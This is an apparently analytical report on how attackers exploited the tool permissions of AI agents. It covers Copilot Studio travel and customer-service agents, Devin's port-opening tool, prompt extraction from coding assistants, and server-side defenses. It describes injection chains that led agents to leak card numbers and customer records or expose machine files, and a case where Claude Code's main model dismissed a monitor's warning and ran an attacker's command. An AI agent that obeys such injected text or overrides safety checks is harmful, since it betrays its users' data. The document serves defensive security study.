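For a customer c, let R be the fields that customers may read and W the fields they may change. If the agent's account can read and edit the whole list, then

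A = {read(r, f), write(r, f) : any reservation r, any field f}

U = {read(r, f) : c owns r, f in R} together with {write(r, f) : c owns r, f in W}

The object-level check, "c owns r", keeps the agent from having excess authority over other people's bookings. The field-level checks, which are the conditions on f, do the same for the customer's own bookings.

Suppose the agent can write to every field in a list of 1,000 reservations with eight fields each, or 8,000 fields in total. A customer owns one reservation and may change two of its fields. An ownership check alone would let the customer change all eight fields of their reservation, including the price. Limiting changes to two fields per reservation without checking ownership would let the customer change 2,000 fields, including the dates of other people's trips. With both checks, the customer can change only the two permitted fields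 in their own reservation.

For the request for reservations 23 to 25, an ownership check on the company's servers would work like this:

1. The customer logs in, and the host program records who they are.
2. The model writes three calls to get item, one for each number.
3. For each call, the host looks up the owner of the reservation and compares it with the logged-in customer.
4. The host passes on any reservation that belongs to the customer and returns an error for the others.

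The host has to take the customer's identity from the login. If the model supplied the customer's email address as a tool parameter, an attacker could type someone else's address. The host also has to check that the record belongs to the logged-in customer before adding it to the model's input. Once the card number is in the input, only the model's instructions keep it from the user.

To protect the price, the host could check the fields in each update against a list of permitted ones. The update item action does not impose this limit itself. Microsoft describes its main input as an "item with changed properties", which can include any field in the record that the account may edit. A stricter design would replace update item with a tool for changing travel dates, whose only inputs are a reservation number and the new dates. The host would then make the SharePoint update itself, and the model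 could not specify a new price. Tenable similarly recommends limiting write access to specific fields, even if the company has to split up its data to do so.

The table shows what each check would do if it were the only one in place. Tenable tried the first two requests. The other two are variations that the same tools appear to allow.

| Request | Ownership check only | Limit on writable fields only |
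|---|---|---|
| Read other customers' reservations | Refused | Allowed, because nothing is written |
| Set the price of one's own trip to $0 | Allowed | Refused |
| Change the dates of another customer's trip | Refused | Allowed |
| Create a new booking with a price of $0 | Allowed | Refused only if the limit also covers create item |

A company could easily overlook the last request. The create item tool accepts a whole new record, so if the company protected the price only in update item, customers might still be able to book free trips. Fields that customers are allowed to change can also affect the price. A customer who adds three guests should pay more, so the server has to recalculate the total after every change.

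The first failure would have been less serious if the agent could read only the fields it needed. To send a summary, it needed a customer's dates and destination, but it hardly needed the full card number. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* suggests isolating or masking such fields. The researchers would then have seen other customers' travel plans, which is still a privacy breach, but not their cards. SharePoint's get item has an option to return only certain columns, but Microsoft presents it as a way around limits on the number of columns. An account that can read the card column can still read it when the option is off.

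A person who builds an agent in Copilot Studio can't rewrite Microsoft's host program to add these checks, but they could put the checks in a separate workflow and have the agent call that instead of SharePoint. Building the workflow takes more skill than writing plain-language instructions, and Copilot Studio's appeal is that its users don't need that skill.

### Whose permissions the agent used

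Tenable does not say whose login the agent used to reach SharePoint. Copilot Studio can run a tool with the credentials of the person who built the agent (the maker) or those of the person using it. If it uses the maker's credentials, every user gets the maker's permissions through the agent. Security researchers at Microsoft list this as a path to privilege escalation. They add that makers often choose this setting for convenience during testing, since it is the default for certain tools. In *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Maxwell-Stewart says it is the default for tool connections in general. He works for BeyondTrust, which sells security products, and gives no figures for how many agents run this way.

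Microsoft advises replacing the maker's credentials with the user's own, or with a system account, wherever possible. The user's own credentials work well for a company's employees, who already have SharePoint accounts, but they would not necessarily have fixed the travel agent. If every user can open the whole reservation list, they can still read each other's bookings. SharePoint can grant access to a single item, so a company could set permissions on every booking, but a travel company's customers probably don't have accounts in its SharePoint. The agent would then need one account that serves everybody, and the company itself would have to check that each booking belongs to the customer requesting it.

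### Whether the tool list mattered

An attacker didn't need the leaked list to get the card details. Customers of this agent look up their bookings by reservation number, so they already know that it can fetch a reservation when given the number. Anyone who has reservation 22 can ask about 23. In the formula k × m × h, k was therefore close to 1 before the agent revealed anything.

It is less clear whether the tool list helped with the price change. The agent openly offered to edit bookings, and customers can see that a booking has a price, so an attacker could have thought to ask for a lower one without seeing the list. The list may have helped by showing that the agent edited bookings with a general update tool, which suggests that it could edit other fields too. But the SharePoint actions are standard, and Microsoft publishes the names and inputs of more than 50 of them. An attacker who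 guessed that the agent used SharePoint could have read about the "update item" action in Microsoft's documentation.

The leak might also have raised m, the chance that the model writes the call. A model that has just answered one improper request may be more willing to answer the next, and a request that names the right action may look more official. Tenable reports no test of this. It could have made the same two requests in new conversations, half of them without the list, and counted how often each succeeded.

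If the operator had kept the list secret but changed nothing else, the first attack would almost certainly still have been possible, and the second probably would have too. With both server-side checks in place, an attacker would have learned from the list only that the agent could create, fetch and update reservations, which customers already knew.

### A target built by the people who attacked it

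Tenable chose the tools, wrote the instructions and put the card details in the same store as the bookings. Its post ends with a link to a product for securing AI systems. Still, a busy employee could easily make the same mistakes when designing an agent.

Tenable also doesn't name the model or report a success rate, so the agent may have shown the cards on the first attempt or the fortieth. The difference matters little to a company using this agent, since attackers can retry, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how well the instruction to verify identity worked.

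The researchers changed a number in a SharePoint list. No payment system was involved, and they took no real trip. A travel company that calculated its bills from that field would have charged nothing for the nights, while one that took the rate from its own price list would only have had a wrong number in its records. The harm from the card leak depends less on the rest of the business, because it happens as soon as the agent sends the details to the wrong person.

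News reports disagree about where the fault was. Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* describes a critical vulnerability in Copilot Studio, while Petri blames the agent's handling of requests and its broad permissions rather than the platform's code. Tenable's findings fit Petri's account better, because the SharePoint actions worked as Microsoft documents them. But Microsoft offers those actions to people who have never had to think about ownership checks, and its security researchers report repeatedly seeing agents with excessive permissions at real companies.

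## A customer-service agent that emailed out its company's customer records

In 2025 Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, attacked a Copilot Studio agent that read a company's incoming email. An outsider with no account got the agent to send back customer records. The agent had no chat window, unlike Tenable's travel agent, which gave its data to whoever was chatting with it.

In October 2024, Microsoft released a video showing a customer-service agent built by the consultancy McKinsey & Company. Zenity Labs' two-part report *AgentFlayer* describes how the company's researchers, inspired by the video, built a simplified copy of the agent and attacked that, not McKinsey's own system. They connected the copy to a Salesforce sandbox (a separate testing environment), as Mitchell (2025) reports in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, so no real customer's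 records leaked.

Zenity sometimes blurs this distinction, as when it concludes that even the biggest companies are vulnerable. McKinsey could have restrictions on its agent that a promotional video would not mention. The test is good evidence about this design, but it can't show whether anyone could have stolen data from McKinsey.

### An inbox open to everyone

The agent's job was to pass each customer's request to the employee who looks after that customer. Zenity gave it these parts:

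- A trigger, which started the agent whenever an email arrived at the customer-service address, whoever sent it.
- A knowledge source, meaning a file that the agent can search. The file was called "Customer Support Account Owners.csv" and matched each customer account to an employee.
- A "get records" tool for Salesforce, where the company kept its customer relationship management (CRM) data, such as customers' details and previous requests.
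- A tool for sending email.

When a customer wrote in, the agent worked out which account the request concerned and found the right employee in the file. It could then fetch the customer's history from Salesforce and email the employee a summary, with no human approval at any step.

This routing job only requires email to the company's own staff, but the email tool would send to any address.

### Discovery

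The researchers played an outsider who had found the customer-service address. In their first email, they told the agent to send the names of its knowledge sources to an outside address, and it did. In a second, slightly changed email, they asked what tools it had, and the agent sent back a list that included the Salesforce and email tools.

The list also included tools that Zenity had never added. One was UniversalSearchTool, which Copilot Studio uses internally to search an agent's knowledge sources. A company that reviews only the tools it added would miss it. In Zenity's test, the tool gave the attacker no extra data, because the researchers had attached the file on purpose and the agent needed some way to read it. But other Copilot Studio agents use the same tool, so an attacker who learns its name from one agent can try it on others.

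A model can invent tool names, as the extraction studies found, but the attacker had good reason to believe this list. It arrived by email, which proved the agent could email a stranger.

The research organisation MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS, and lists this attack as case study AML.CS0037. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, a copy of the record, classes it as an exercise and divides it into 14 steps. In outline, they are:

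1. Reconnaissance: the attacker looks for support addresses on the target's website, writes to them and checks the automatic replies for signs of an agent.
2. First injection: the attacker sends an email that tells any agent reading it to reply to an address of the attacker's choosing. A reply there confirms that an agent reads the inbox and obeys text it finds in it.
3. Discovery: the attacker adapts the same email to get the names of the file and the Salesforce tool.
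4. Preparation: the attacker uses those names to write new injections.
5. Collection: the agent retrieves the whole file and then the CRM records.
6. Exfiltration: the agent sends the data to the attacker.

Discovery takes up four of the 14 steps, more than any other stage. The ATLAS sequence also starts earlier than Zenity's account, in which the attacker already knows which inbox to write to. An inbox that an agent reads may look the same from outside as one that a person reads, so a real attacker would first have to find out which it was.

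### From names to records

In their next email, the researchers named the file and asked for its contents. The agent sent Zenity Labs the whole file, which had only about ten rows because this was a test. Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows in one message.

The last email named the Salesforce tool and explained how to use it to fetch customer data. The agent replied with dozens of full customer records, as many as would fit in one email. No employee opened a message or clicked on anything.

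The researchers received dozens of records from a test system, although Zenity describes the attack as the theft of the company's entire CRM and the ATLAS record says that the agent retrieved every record. At 100 rows per message, a file of 5,000 rows would take 50 emails. Zenity does not report stealing data in batches. It would probably work, since each new email starts the agent again, but the company would also have 50 chances to notice the same outside address.

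Like Tenable, Zenity gives no success rate and does not name the model.

### How a stranger got the agent's access

Someone who writes to a customer-service address is entitled to have their request forwarded and perhaps to have an employee look up their own account, so U is very small. A contains reading every record the agent's Salesforce connection can reach and sending any text to any address. Almost all of A is therefore excess authority when the agent handles a stranger's email. The escalation was vertical because the stranger got data that the company had made available to its staff.

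Salesforce accepted the request because it came through the agent's valid connection. The trigger didn't check who had written the email, and the model chose what to read based on the email.

Like the travel agent's customers, the sender has no login that the agent could use instead, so the company must add its own check on which records the agent can read for each email. For example, the host program could match the sender's address to a customer account and fetch only that account's records. An attacker who forged a customer's address could still make the agent read that customer's records, but not everyone else's.

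Zenity advises specifying which addresses may trigger the agent. This suits an internal mailbox but is awkward for customer service, since new customers write from addresses the company has never seen. It also wouldn't stop an attack by an existing customer.

### Why the email tool completed the attack

The attacker could not use the records without a way to get them out. The travel agent's answers appeared in the attacker's chat window, but the customer-service agent had no conversation with the attacker, so anything it read stayed inside the system until it called a tool that sent the data elsewhere. Microsoft (2026) draws a similar distinction between an injection that distorts a summary and one that makes an agent act.

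An agent has what Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta" when it can access private data, is exposed to an attacker's text, and has a way to send data out. Zenity's agent needed some form of all three to do its job, because it had to look up customers, read strangers' emails, and write to employees.

The theft required the agent to read the customer records and then email them out. The company could have stopped it by blocking either step.

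Restricting who the agent can email is easier in this case. The account-owners file already lists the employees who should receive the emails, so the host could refuse every other recipient. Better still, ordinary code could look up the employee's address and fill it in, so the model never chose a recipient. Either change would also have stopped the discovery phase, because the agent sent the names of its file and tools through the same email tool.

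An attacker could still have misled an employee, for instance by getting the agent to write a false customer history. The company would need to deal with that separately, but its customer records would not have leaked.

### Whether the attacker needed the names

An email that asked for "customer records" might have worked without naming any tool, because the model already had its tool definitions and routinely matches plain-language requests to tools. Zenity does not report trying this. It presents discovery as preparation for the theft, and its later emails did use the names it had found.

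The names were probably more useful by email than they would have been in a chat. Someone chatting with an agent can see where a request went wrong and correct it. An attacker who sends an email may get no answer, and so can't tell whether the agent refused, misunderstood or never read it. Using the names makes the request more precise, which removes some of those possibilities.

Discovery also helps an attacker choose a target. According to the ATLAS entry on tool discovery, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, an attacker can learn which data sources an agent can reach and whether it can send email. An attacker who has found 20 agents can then concentrate on the few that can both reach data and send email.

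Two attacks by Capsule Security, a start-up that sells protection for agents while they run, allow a rough comparison. Capsule Security (2026) announced them on 15 April 2026 in the same press release as its first $7 million of funding.

The first attack, ShareLeak, targeted a Copilot Studio agent that processed forms submitted through SharePoint. The attacker typed instructions into a comment field and made them look like a system message. Copilot Studio put this text next to the agent's real instructions without sanitizing it. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the agent then collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected SharePoint lists and emailed them out.

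The second, PipeLeak, was an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents. It began with a public form for potential customers, known as leads. The form accepted any text without a login, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). When an employee later asked the agent to review the attacker's submission, the agent followed the instructions hidden in it. It fetched other leads' records with a function called GetLeadsInformation and emailed them out. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that his team found no limit on how many records the agent would send (*Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, 2026).

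Neither CSO Online nor VentureBeat describes a discovery phase in either attack. In ShareLeak, the attacker's text directed the agent to SharePoint lists and Outlook, Microsoft's email program. Someone who knew the form ran on SharePoint could have guessed both. For PipeLeak, CSO Online gives the function's name but does not say whether the attacker's text included it or the agent chose the function on its own. Capsule could have known the name from its own test setup.

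So these attacks apparently worked without first getting a tool list from the agent. That makes it less likely that Zenity's discovery phase was necessary, but an outsider who knew no names might still have failed.

### A filter on the incoming text

Zenity reported its attack to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. When Zenity tested the fix the next day, its emails no longer worked. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the result sobering, although its writer admits to being instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports.

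Microsoft did not explain the fix. Zenity inferred from its tests that the fix was mainly a classifier that recognises injected text and blocks it before it reaches the agent. Zenity argues that this can't be enough, because an attacker can express the same instruction in another language or tone, or hide it in text about a harmless subject. Zenity compares the fix to blocking one sample of a computer virus. In a statement that Mitchell quotes, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury said that this weakness can't be fixed and will have to be managed.

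This argument also helps Zenity sell its products, but later events support it. Seven months after the fix, on 24 November 2025, Capsule found ShareLeak on the same platform. During the tests, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but did not stop the agent from sending out the data. The company's system for preventing data loss did not react because the agent had sent the email through an authorised Outlook action.

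Microsoft patched ShareLeak on 15 January 2026. The flaw is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, as *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Capsule called the flaw critical in its press release, but Microsoft scored it 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high. Claw Times later claimed that the patch had failed, but the VentureBeat article it cites doesn't support this, because it doesn't report that Capsule repeated the attack after the patch.

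A filter still helps, because it blocks attackers who copy a published attack and forces others to experiment, which may attract attention. But a filter that will probably catch an attacker's email is not enough protection when the agent can send the company's whole customer database to a stranger.

### Microsoft's check on each tool call

In January 2026, Microsoft described a different kind of protection for Copilot Studio. Before the agent runs a tool or searches a knowledge source, Copilot Studio sends details of the planned step to Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, including the tool's inputs, the results of earlier steps and information about the user. Defender then allows or blocks the step.

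One of Microsoft's examples closely resembles Zenity's attack. A finance agent processes every email that arrives in an invoice mailbox, and it can update the CRM, send email and search an uploaded policy file. An outsider sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the file for sensitive information and send it back. Defender blocks the search. In another example, the instructions are in a shared document, and Defender acts later, when the agent tries to email a confidential file to an outside domain.

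This answers part of Zenity's argument. An attacker can reword an email endlessly, but the tool call must still send the data somewhere the attacker can receive it. The check also runs in the host, after the model has written its call, so it can work even if the injection fully controls the model.

But Defender judges whether a call looks malicious, while an authorisation check would establish whether the sender is entitled to the data. In the formula, Defender lowers h for suspicious calls but doesn't make it zero for everything in A ∖ U. An attacker might still succeed by making a request for customer records look like ordinary business. Elia Zaitsev of the security company CrowdStrike told VentureBeat that analysing intent "cannot always work". CrowdStrike sells a competing approach that monitors what agents did, but his point seems right. A rule that only employees may receive the agent's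 emails could be enforced without judging intent.

Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks Defender catches or how often it blocks legitimate work. According to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, run-time monitoring is off until somebody sets it up.

In Microsoft's remaining example, an attacker questions a public support chatbot to find out what tools and data it has. Defender detects the probing and blocks the tool calls that follow from it. Probing can therefore warn the defender as well as help the attacker, but an attacker who guesses correctly and skips it gives no such warning.

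### Salesforce and the other ways out

Salesforce at first called the method PipeLeak used to send data out "configuration-specific" and recommended that a person approve the agent's actions. Paz replied that an agent is not really an agent if a human has to approve every operation. His objection is fair if every action needs approval, but not if only emails sent outside the company do. Zenity's routing agent normally emailed only staff, so this narrower rule would rarely have interrupted it. According to Claw Times, Salesforce later told VentureBeat that it had fixed the specific scenario and now requires human confirmation by default when an agent sends email.

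Researchers also found ways to get data out of Agentforce without email. In September 2025 another security company, Noma, had disclosed an attack called ForcedLeak, and Salesforce responded by restricting its agents to a list of trusted web addresses. PipeLeak got around that restriction by using email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes SalesBleed, which Zenity published in September 2026. SalesBleed also began with a form for leads, but it sent the data out through DNS, the system computers use to look up domain names. An attacker can hide data in the name being looked up. Zenity reported the flaws in June, and Salesforce finished fixing them on 18 August.

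SalesBleed's injected text was a request for company names and deal sizes. Zenity notes that it could have covered anything the agent's Query Records tool could reach, which in a typical setup includes accounts and contacts. The measures Salesforce has described for these attacks mostly restrict how data leaves. Limiting what the agent can read would help whichever route an attacker uses. If an agent reviewing a lead could open only that lead, the attacker would get back little more than what they typed into the form.

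## Coding agents: a port-opening tool in Devin and leaked prompts in other assistants

A coding agent writes and runs programs, so its tools usually give it more access than a customer-service agent has. Cognition's Devin works on its own cloud machine, with a command line and a web browser. In April 2025, Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, read Devin's system prompt to see which tools it listed and noticed one that could open the machine to the public internet. *AI Kill Chain in Action*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how a hostile web page could get Devin to use that tool. Rehberger attacked the real product, using an account that cost him $500 for 30 days, whereas Tenable and Zenity attacked agents they had built themselves.

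### What the tool was for

A port is a numbered entry point on a computer. A program that accepts connections, such as a web server, listens on a port, and other programs reach it using the machine's address and the port number. While a developer is building a website, its server usually accepts connections only from the same machine or a private network. This is safe, but it makes it hard to show the unfinished site to a colleague or receive automatic messages from an outside service. Microsoft gives both as reasons for using Dev tunnels, its port-sharing service.

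Devin's expose_port tool creates a public web address that leads to a port on Devin's machine. Its definition describes it as a way for users to try out a website that Devin has built. The only safeguard in the definition is an instruction to the model to make sure that the site doesn't rely on other services running on the machine, and the model has to apply it. This instruction doesn't clearly rule out Rehberger's attack, because a simple file server may not need any other service.

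### From a web page to the machine's files

Suppose a developer asks Devin to investigate a bug report, and the report leads to a page that an attacker controls. In Rehberger's demonstration, the attack then went as follows:

1. Devin opened the page and followed the instructions on it.
2. It started a web server that offered the files on its machine.
3. It called expose_port, which returned a public address for that server.
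4. Devin's chat window loaded an image from the attacker's website, and the request for the image included the address.
5. Rehberger, as the attacker, opened the address and could read the files.

Devin took these steps without asking for approval. It can also take tasks from Slack and work on them unsupervised, so the developer might not have been watching.

Devin refused Rehberger's first attempts but carried out a staged version without objection. In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, a December talk, Rehberger (2025) says that Devin often refused the single-stage version but the staged one "works consistently". He gives no success rates.

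The attacker here is whoever wrote the web page, not the developer using the agent. That person has no right to run anything on the developer's machine, so U is empty and everything in A is excess authority. But the developer is entitled to open a port, so a check of the logged-in user's permissions would have allowed the call, as in PortSwigger's exercise with the planted text.

The damage depends on what is stored on the machine. A coding agent needs its user's source code and often credentials too. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* explains that secrets users store in Devin become environment variables, which are named settings that any program on the machine can read.

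### Whether the attacker needed this tool

Rehberger found the expose_port tool by reading Devin's prompt, and might not have thought of it otherwise. A customer who asked Devin to build a website might also have learned of the tool, because Devin would have sent them a public address for testing.

An attacker had other ways to get the same data, though. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger got Devin to download and run a program that gave him remote control of the machine. He also got it to send out its secrets, both with ordinary network commands and by visiting a web address that contained them. Anyone could guess that a coding agent has a command line and a browser, and Devin had unrestricted internet access by default. Reading the prompt therefore revealed one more route into a machine that would have been about as vulnerable if Cognition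 had hidden the tool's name or even removed the tool.

Knowing about such a tool can still help an attacker who looks at other agents. Rehberger found a similar one in the prompt of Manus, a general-purpose agent from the start-up Butterfly Effect. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an attack through a PDF that Manus was summarising. The attack made Manus open the port of a code editor on its machine and send out the editor's password, which gave Rehberger full control of the machine. He reported this on 1 June 2025 and exchanged messages with the Manus team, but got no clear commitment to a fix.

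### Cognition's response

Cognition's *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025) invites researchers to email the company about flaws so that it can deal with them promptly. Rehberger reported the Devin attacks on 6 April 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report a few days later but did not answer his follow-up questions about a fix. He published the port attack on 8 August, 124 days after reporting it.

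The post was one of a series Rehberger published that month about flaws in different AI tools. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) observes that vendors had left an alarming number of these flaws unfixed, mostly where a fix would have made the tool much less useful. He concludes that some of the systems are "simply insecure as designed".

Cognition has since added controls that match several of Rehberger's recommendations. According to Cognition's *Security profiles*, an administrator can limit a Devin session to a list of approved internet destinations. If Devin needs another one, it asks, and a person can approve the request. In November 2026, Cognition added an option that stops images from other websites loading until the user clicks on them, and a setting that lets customers choose whether each MCP tool runs freely, only with approval or not at all (Cognition, 2026).

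The image option would have stopped the address from leaking the way it did in Rehberger's demonstration. The list of destinations could have kept Devin away from the attacker's page. But most software teams would have to allow GitHub, the code-hosting site, so the list would not have protected Devin from hostile text in a bug report there. Both controls are optional, and sessions without a security profile still run unrestricted. Rehberger had advised Cognition to block outbound connections by default.

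Neither the page on security profiles nor the release notes from 19 October to 16 November 2026 mention expose_port or Rehberger's report. The tool is built into Devin, so the new settings for MCP tools may not apply to it. Adversa AI, a security vendor, still lists expose_port as a tool that runs without approval in *Devin Agent Security Risks*, but it relies largely on Rehberger's posts and reports no new test. So it is unclear whether the original attack would work today.

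### One prompt for every customer

The travel agent's tool list would mainly help someone attack that travel agent. But Devin's customers all get the same built-in tools and instructions, so an attacker can buy an account, extract the prompt and use what it reveals against any other customer. Rehberger has published the full prompt from April 2025, so later attackers don't need to extract it.

An attacker can also test an attack in their own account, where no victim sees the failures. Devin refused Rehberger's first attempts in his account, but a real attacker could keep testing and send the victim only the version that worked. In the formula, reading the prompt raises k for every customer at once, and testing raises m.

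This weakens a defence that looks for suspicious questions, such as the one Microsoft describes for Copilot Studio, because the victim's company can't detect questions that an attacker asks in a different account. The vendor could detect them if it monitored all its customers' sessions.

The attacker's copy won't always match the victim's, because vendors update their prompts and customers add their own instructions and tools. A shared product also helps the vendor, who could protect every customer with a single change to expose_port.

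### Recovering prompts from six coding assistants

In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025), Xie, Luo and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Fudan University extracted prompts from their own copies of other coding agents, then used those prompts in attacks. They tested Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. Most of these let the user choose between several companies' models, so the team tested 25 combinations of assistant and model. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Cursor's Composer 1 and Windsurf's SWE-1.5.

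Their method, ToolLeak, extracts hidden context through a tool's arguments, as ContextLeak does, but the attacker is the user, who wants the vendor's instructions. The model refuses less often than when someone asks for the prompt in the chat, apparently because it treats the request as routine form-filling.

ToolLeak recovered more than any older method in 18 of the 25 combinations of real assistant and model. On Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, it recovered only 13% of the known sentences, compared with 87% for an older method. GPT-5 also resisted it well in the real assistants, perhaps because of its training or a filter on tool arguments.

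The percentages are less impressive than they look because the researchers had no original prompts to compare with. Instead, they pooled the sentences that all the methods extracted from a given combination and calculated each method's share. A method that extracted a single sentence would score 100% if the others extracted nothing. They also used only the best of ten attempts for each method. When they inspected the extracted text by hand, they found coherent tool schemas and safety rules rather than invented ones.

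In a separate test, Xie and colleagues took the assistants' prompts from a public collection of leaks and gave them to five models. The text ToolLeak recovered scored between 0.89 and 0.96 for similarity in meaning, depending on the assistant, while no older method scored above 0.70. The wording matched less well. On a measure where 0 means identical, ToolLeak scored 0.65 for Claude Code's prompt, almost the same as the best older method (0.66). The researchers' claim that they extracted nearly the entire prompt is therefore too strong for Claude Code, though an attacker who wants to know which tools exist may not need the exact wording.

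### From the prompts to running commands

In the second stage, the researchers tried to run their own commands on a victim's computer (remote code execution). They assumed that the victim had connected a tool the attacker controlled, which can happen if the attacker publishes a tool that looks useful or takes over an abandoned one. Xie and colleagues cite a survey of 67,057 MCP servers in which Xiaofan Li and Xing Gao found that an attacker could take over 212 through the maintainer's account and 304 through a redirected link.

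In these tests, the user asked for a harmless maze game. Text in the definition and results of the attacker's tool steered the assistant into running a command with its own built-in command tool, which the attacker could not call directly. The researchers used the leaked prompts to adapt the attack to each assistant by inserting the name of its command tool, copying its formatting and avoiding wording that made it refuse.

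On the older releases, the attack worked on all 25 combinations, with a success rate of 80% or more on 15 of them and a lowest rate of 20%. The researchers later tested newer releases with newer models, except for Copilot, because GitHub had stopped accepting new individual subscribers. The attack failed every time on 11 of these 18 combinations.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded in up to ten attempts on four of the assistants. The researchers counted a success when the assistant called its command tool with the attacker's command.

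| Assistant | Older release, Sonnet 4.5 | Newer release, Sonnet 4.5 | Newer release, Sonnet 4.6 | Newer release, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Windsurf | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Cursor | 100% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Code | 70% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

Cursor and Claude Code now give the model only the names of outside tools instead of their full descriptions, so an attacker's description may never reach the model. The first two columns use the same model, so the difference between them shows the effect of the new releases. Attack success fell sharply on Cursor and Claude Code but not on Cline or Windsurf.

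The researchers call this redesign the decisive defence. But Sonnet 4.6 also resisted every attempt on Cline and Windsurf, which had no comparable redesign. The right newer model was therefore enough to stop these particular attempts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the attacker's instructions every time on the same two assistants.

Zero successes in ten attempts doesn't prove that an assistant is safe. An attack that works one time in ten would fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

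The study also doesn't show how much the leaked prompts helped. The researchers call extraction a prerequisite for their two detailed examples, on Cursor and Claude Code, but they didn't run the same attack without the leaked details. Their other attacks hid everything in the tool's description, so the comparison mainly shows how much it helps to also use the tool's results. All six assistants have a command tool, and a model might have found it from a plain-language request. An attacker who wanted the tool's exact name could have looked in the public collection the researchers used.

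The leaked prompts for Cline and Trae restrict running commands from outside sources without the user's confirmation, while Cursor's has no such rule. The researchers think this explains why the older Cline and Trae were harder to attack. With GPT-5, the attack worked 20% of the time on both, compared with 90% on Cursor. But with Grok 4 and both Claude models, it worked every time on both Cline and Cursor, so the rule seems to have helped only with some models.

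### Approval outside the chat

Claude Code had a further safeguard in the older tests. Before running a command, it sent the command to a second, smaller model, which received none of the attacker's text and correctly flagged the command as an injection. But Claude Code passed this warning to the main model, which the attacker had already misled. The main model treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command.

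Rehberger's main recommendation to Cognition would avoid this mistake. He advised the company not to rely on the model's behaviour, on instructions in the prompt or on confirmations in the chat. The user should approve sensitive operations through a separate channel, which security specialists call out-of-band approval. For expose_port, it could work like this:

1. The model writes a call to open a port.
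2. The host program recognises expose_port as a sensitive tool and holds the call.
3. The host shows the user the tool's name and arguments in a message that the model didn't write.
4. The user presses a button to approve or refuse, and the host reads the answer directly.
5. The host runs the call only if the user approved it.

Confirmation in the chat is weaker than approval through the host because the model writes the question and interprets the answer. An attacker who controls the model can make it ask a misleading question or none at all. With approval through the host, h becomes the chance that the user agrees. A developer who had asked Devin to look into a bug would probably wonder why it was trying to publish something on the internet.

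A request to open a port must include enough information for the user to decide whether to approve it. "Open port 8000" could mean a preview of a new website or a server offering every file on the machine, and a user expecting a preview might approve either. The host could reduce this risk by naming the program that uses the port and the folder it serves.

The agent must also be unable to change the setting that requires approval. In another attack from the same month, Rehberger got GitHub Copilot to edit its own settings file and turn approvals off. Microsoft fixed that flaw in August 2025, according to his December talk.

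Requiring approval slows down an agent that people want to run unattended. Suppose Devin runs 200 commands and opens one port during a task, and the user takes an average of 20 minutes to answer each request. Requiring approval only for the port would add 20 minutes, but an attacker could still use the command line to send the files out. Requiring it for every command as well would add almost three days, and the user would probably stop reading the requests long before the end.

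Cognition's own products show this trade-off. Cognition says that in normal mode, Devin's command-line version asks before it runs shell commands or edits files, and that in Bypass mode it never asks. For unattended work, Cognition suggests a sandbox in which the operating system limits the files and network destinations the agent can reach. The cloud version can ask for permission through approve and deny buttons in Slack, which a user can press from a phone. This can count as approval outside the chat, provided the host reads the button press without involving the model. But Cognition also has a setting that approves some actions automatically, which saves time but removes the user's check on those actions.

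Limits that work without a person's involvement suit unattended agents better. By default, only the person who created one of Microsoft's tunnels can connect to it, and anonymous access has to be turned on separately. If expose_port had worked this way, the developer could still have tested a website, but the attacker would have reached a login page. Rehberger suggested a similar limit for Manus, with the opened port accepting connections only from approved addresses. He called this the most obvious practical defence.

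The other routes out of the machine also need limits. The cloud version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex works offline by default after setup. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it also removes stored secrets before the agent starts. A post by Willison (2026) includes similar advice to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restrict their outbound connections, monitor them and keep cloud credentials away from them. An agent that works offline can't look up documentation or investigate a bug report on a website, so some users will turn access back on. They could limit access to the sites the task needs and still require approval for rare actions such as opening a port to the public.

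## An investment assistant whose tool descriptions pointed to flaws in the tools

Devin's port-opening tool and the travel agent's SharePoint tools worked as intended, and the attackers misused them. A tool can also have a flaw in its code that lets it do things its developer never intended. A leaked description of the tool may then help an attacker find that flaw.

In May 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, built an investment assistant with several such flaws and attacked it in nine ways. The company, which sells products that protect AI agents, describes the attacks in *AI Agents Are Here. So Are the Threats* (2025).

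### Three agents and their tools

The assistant served many users and divided its work among three agents:

- The orchestration agent talked to the user, passed tasks to the other two agents and combined their answers.
- The news agent found and summarised financial news, using a Google search tool and a tool that reads web pages.
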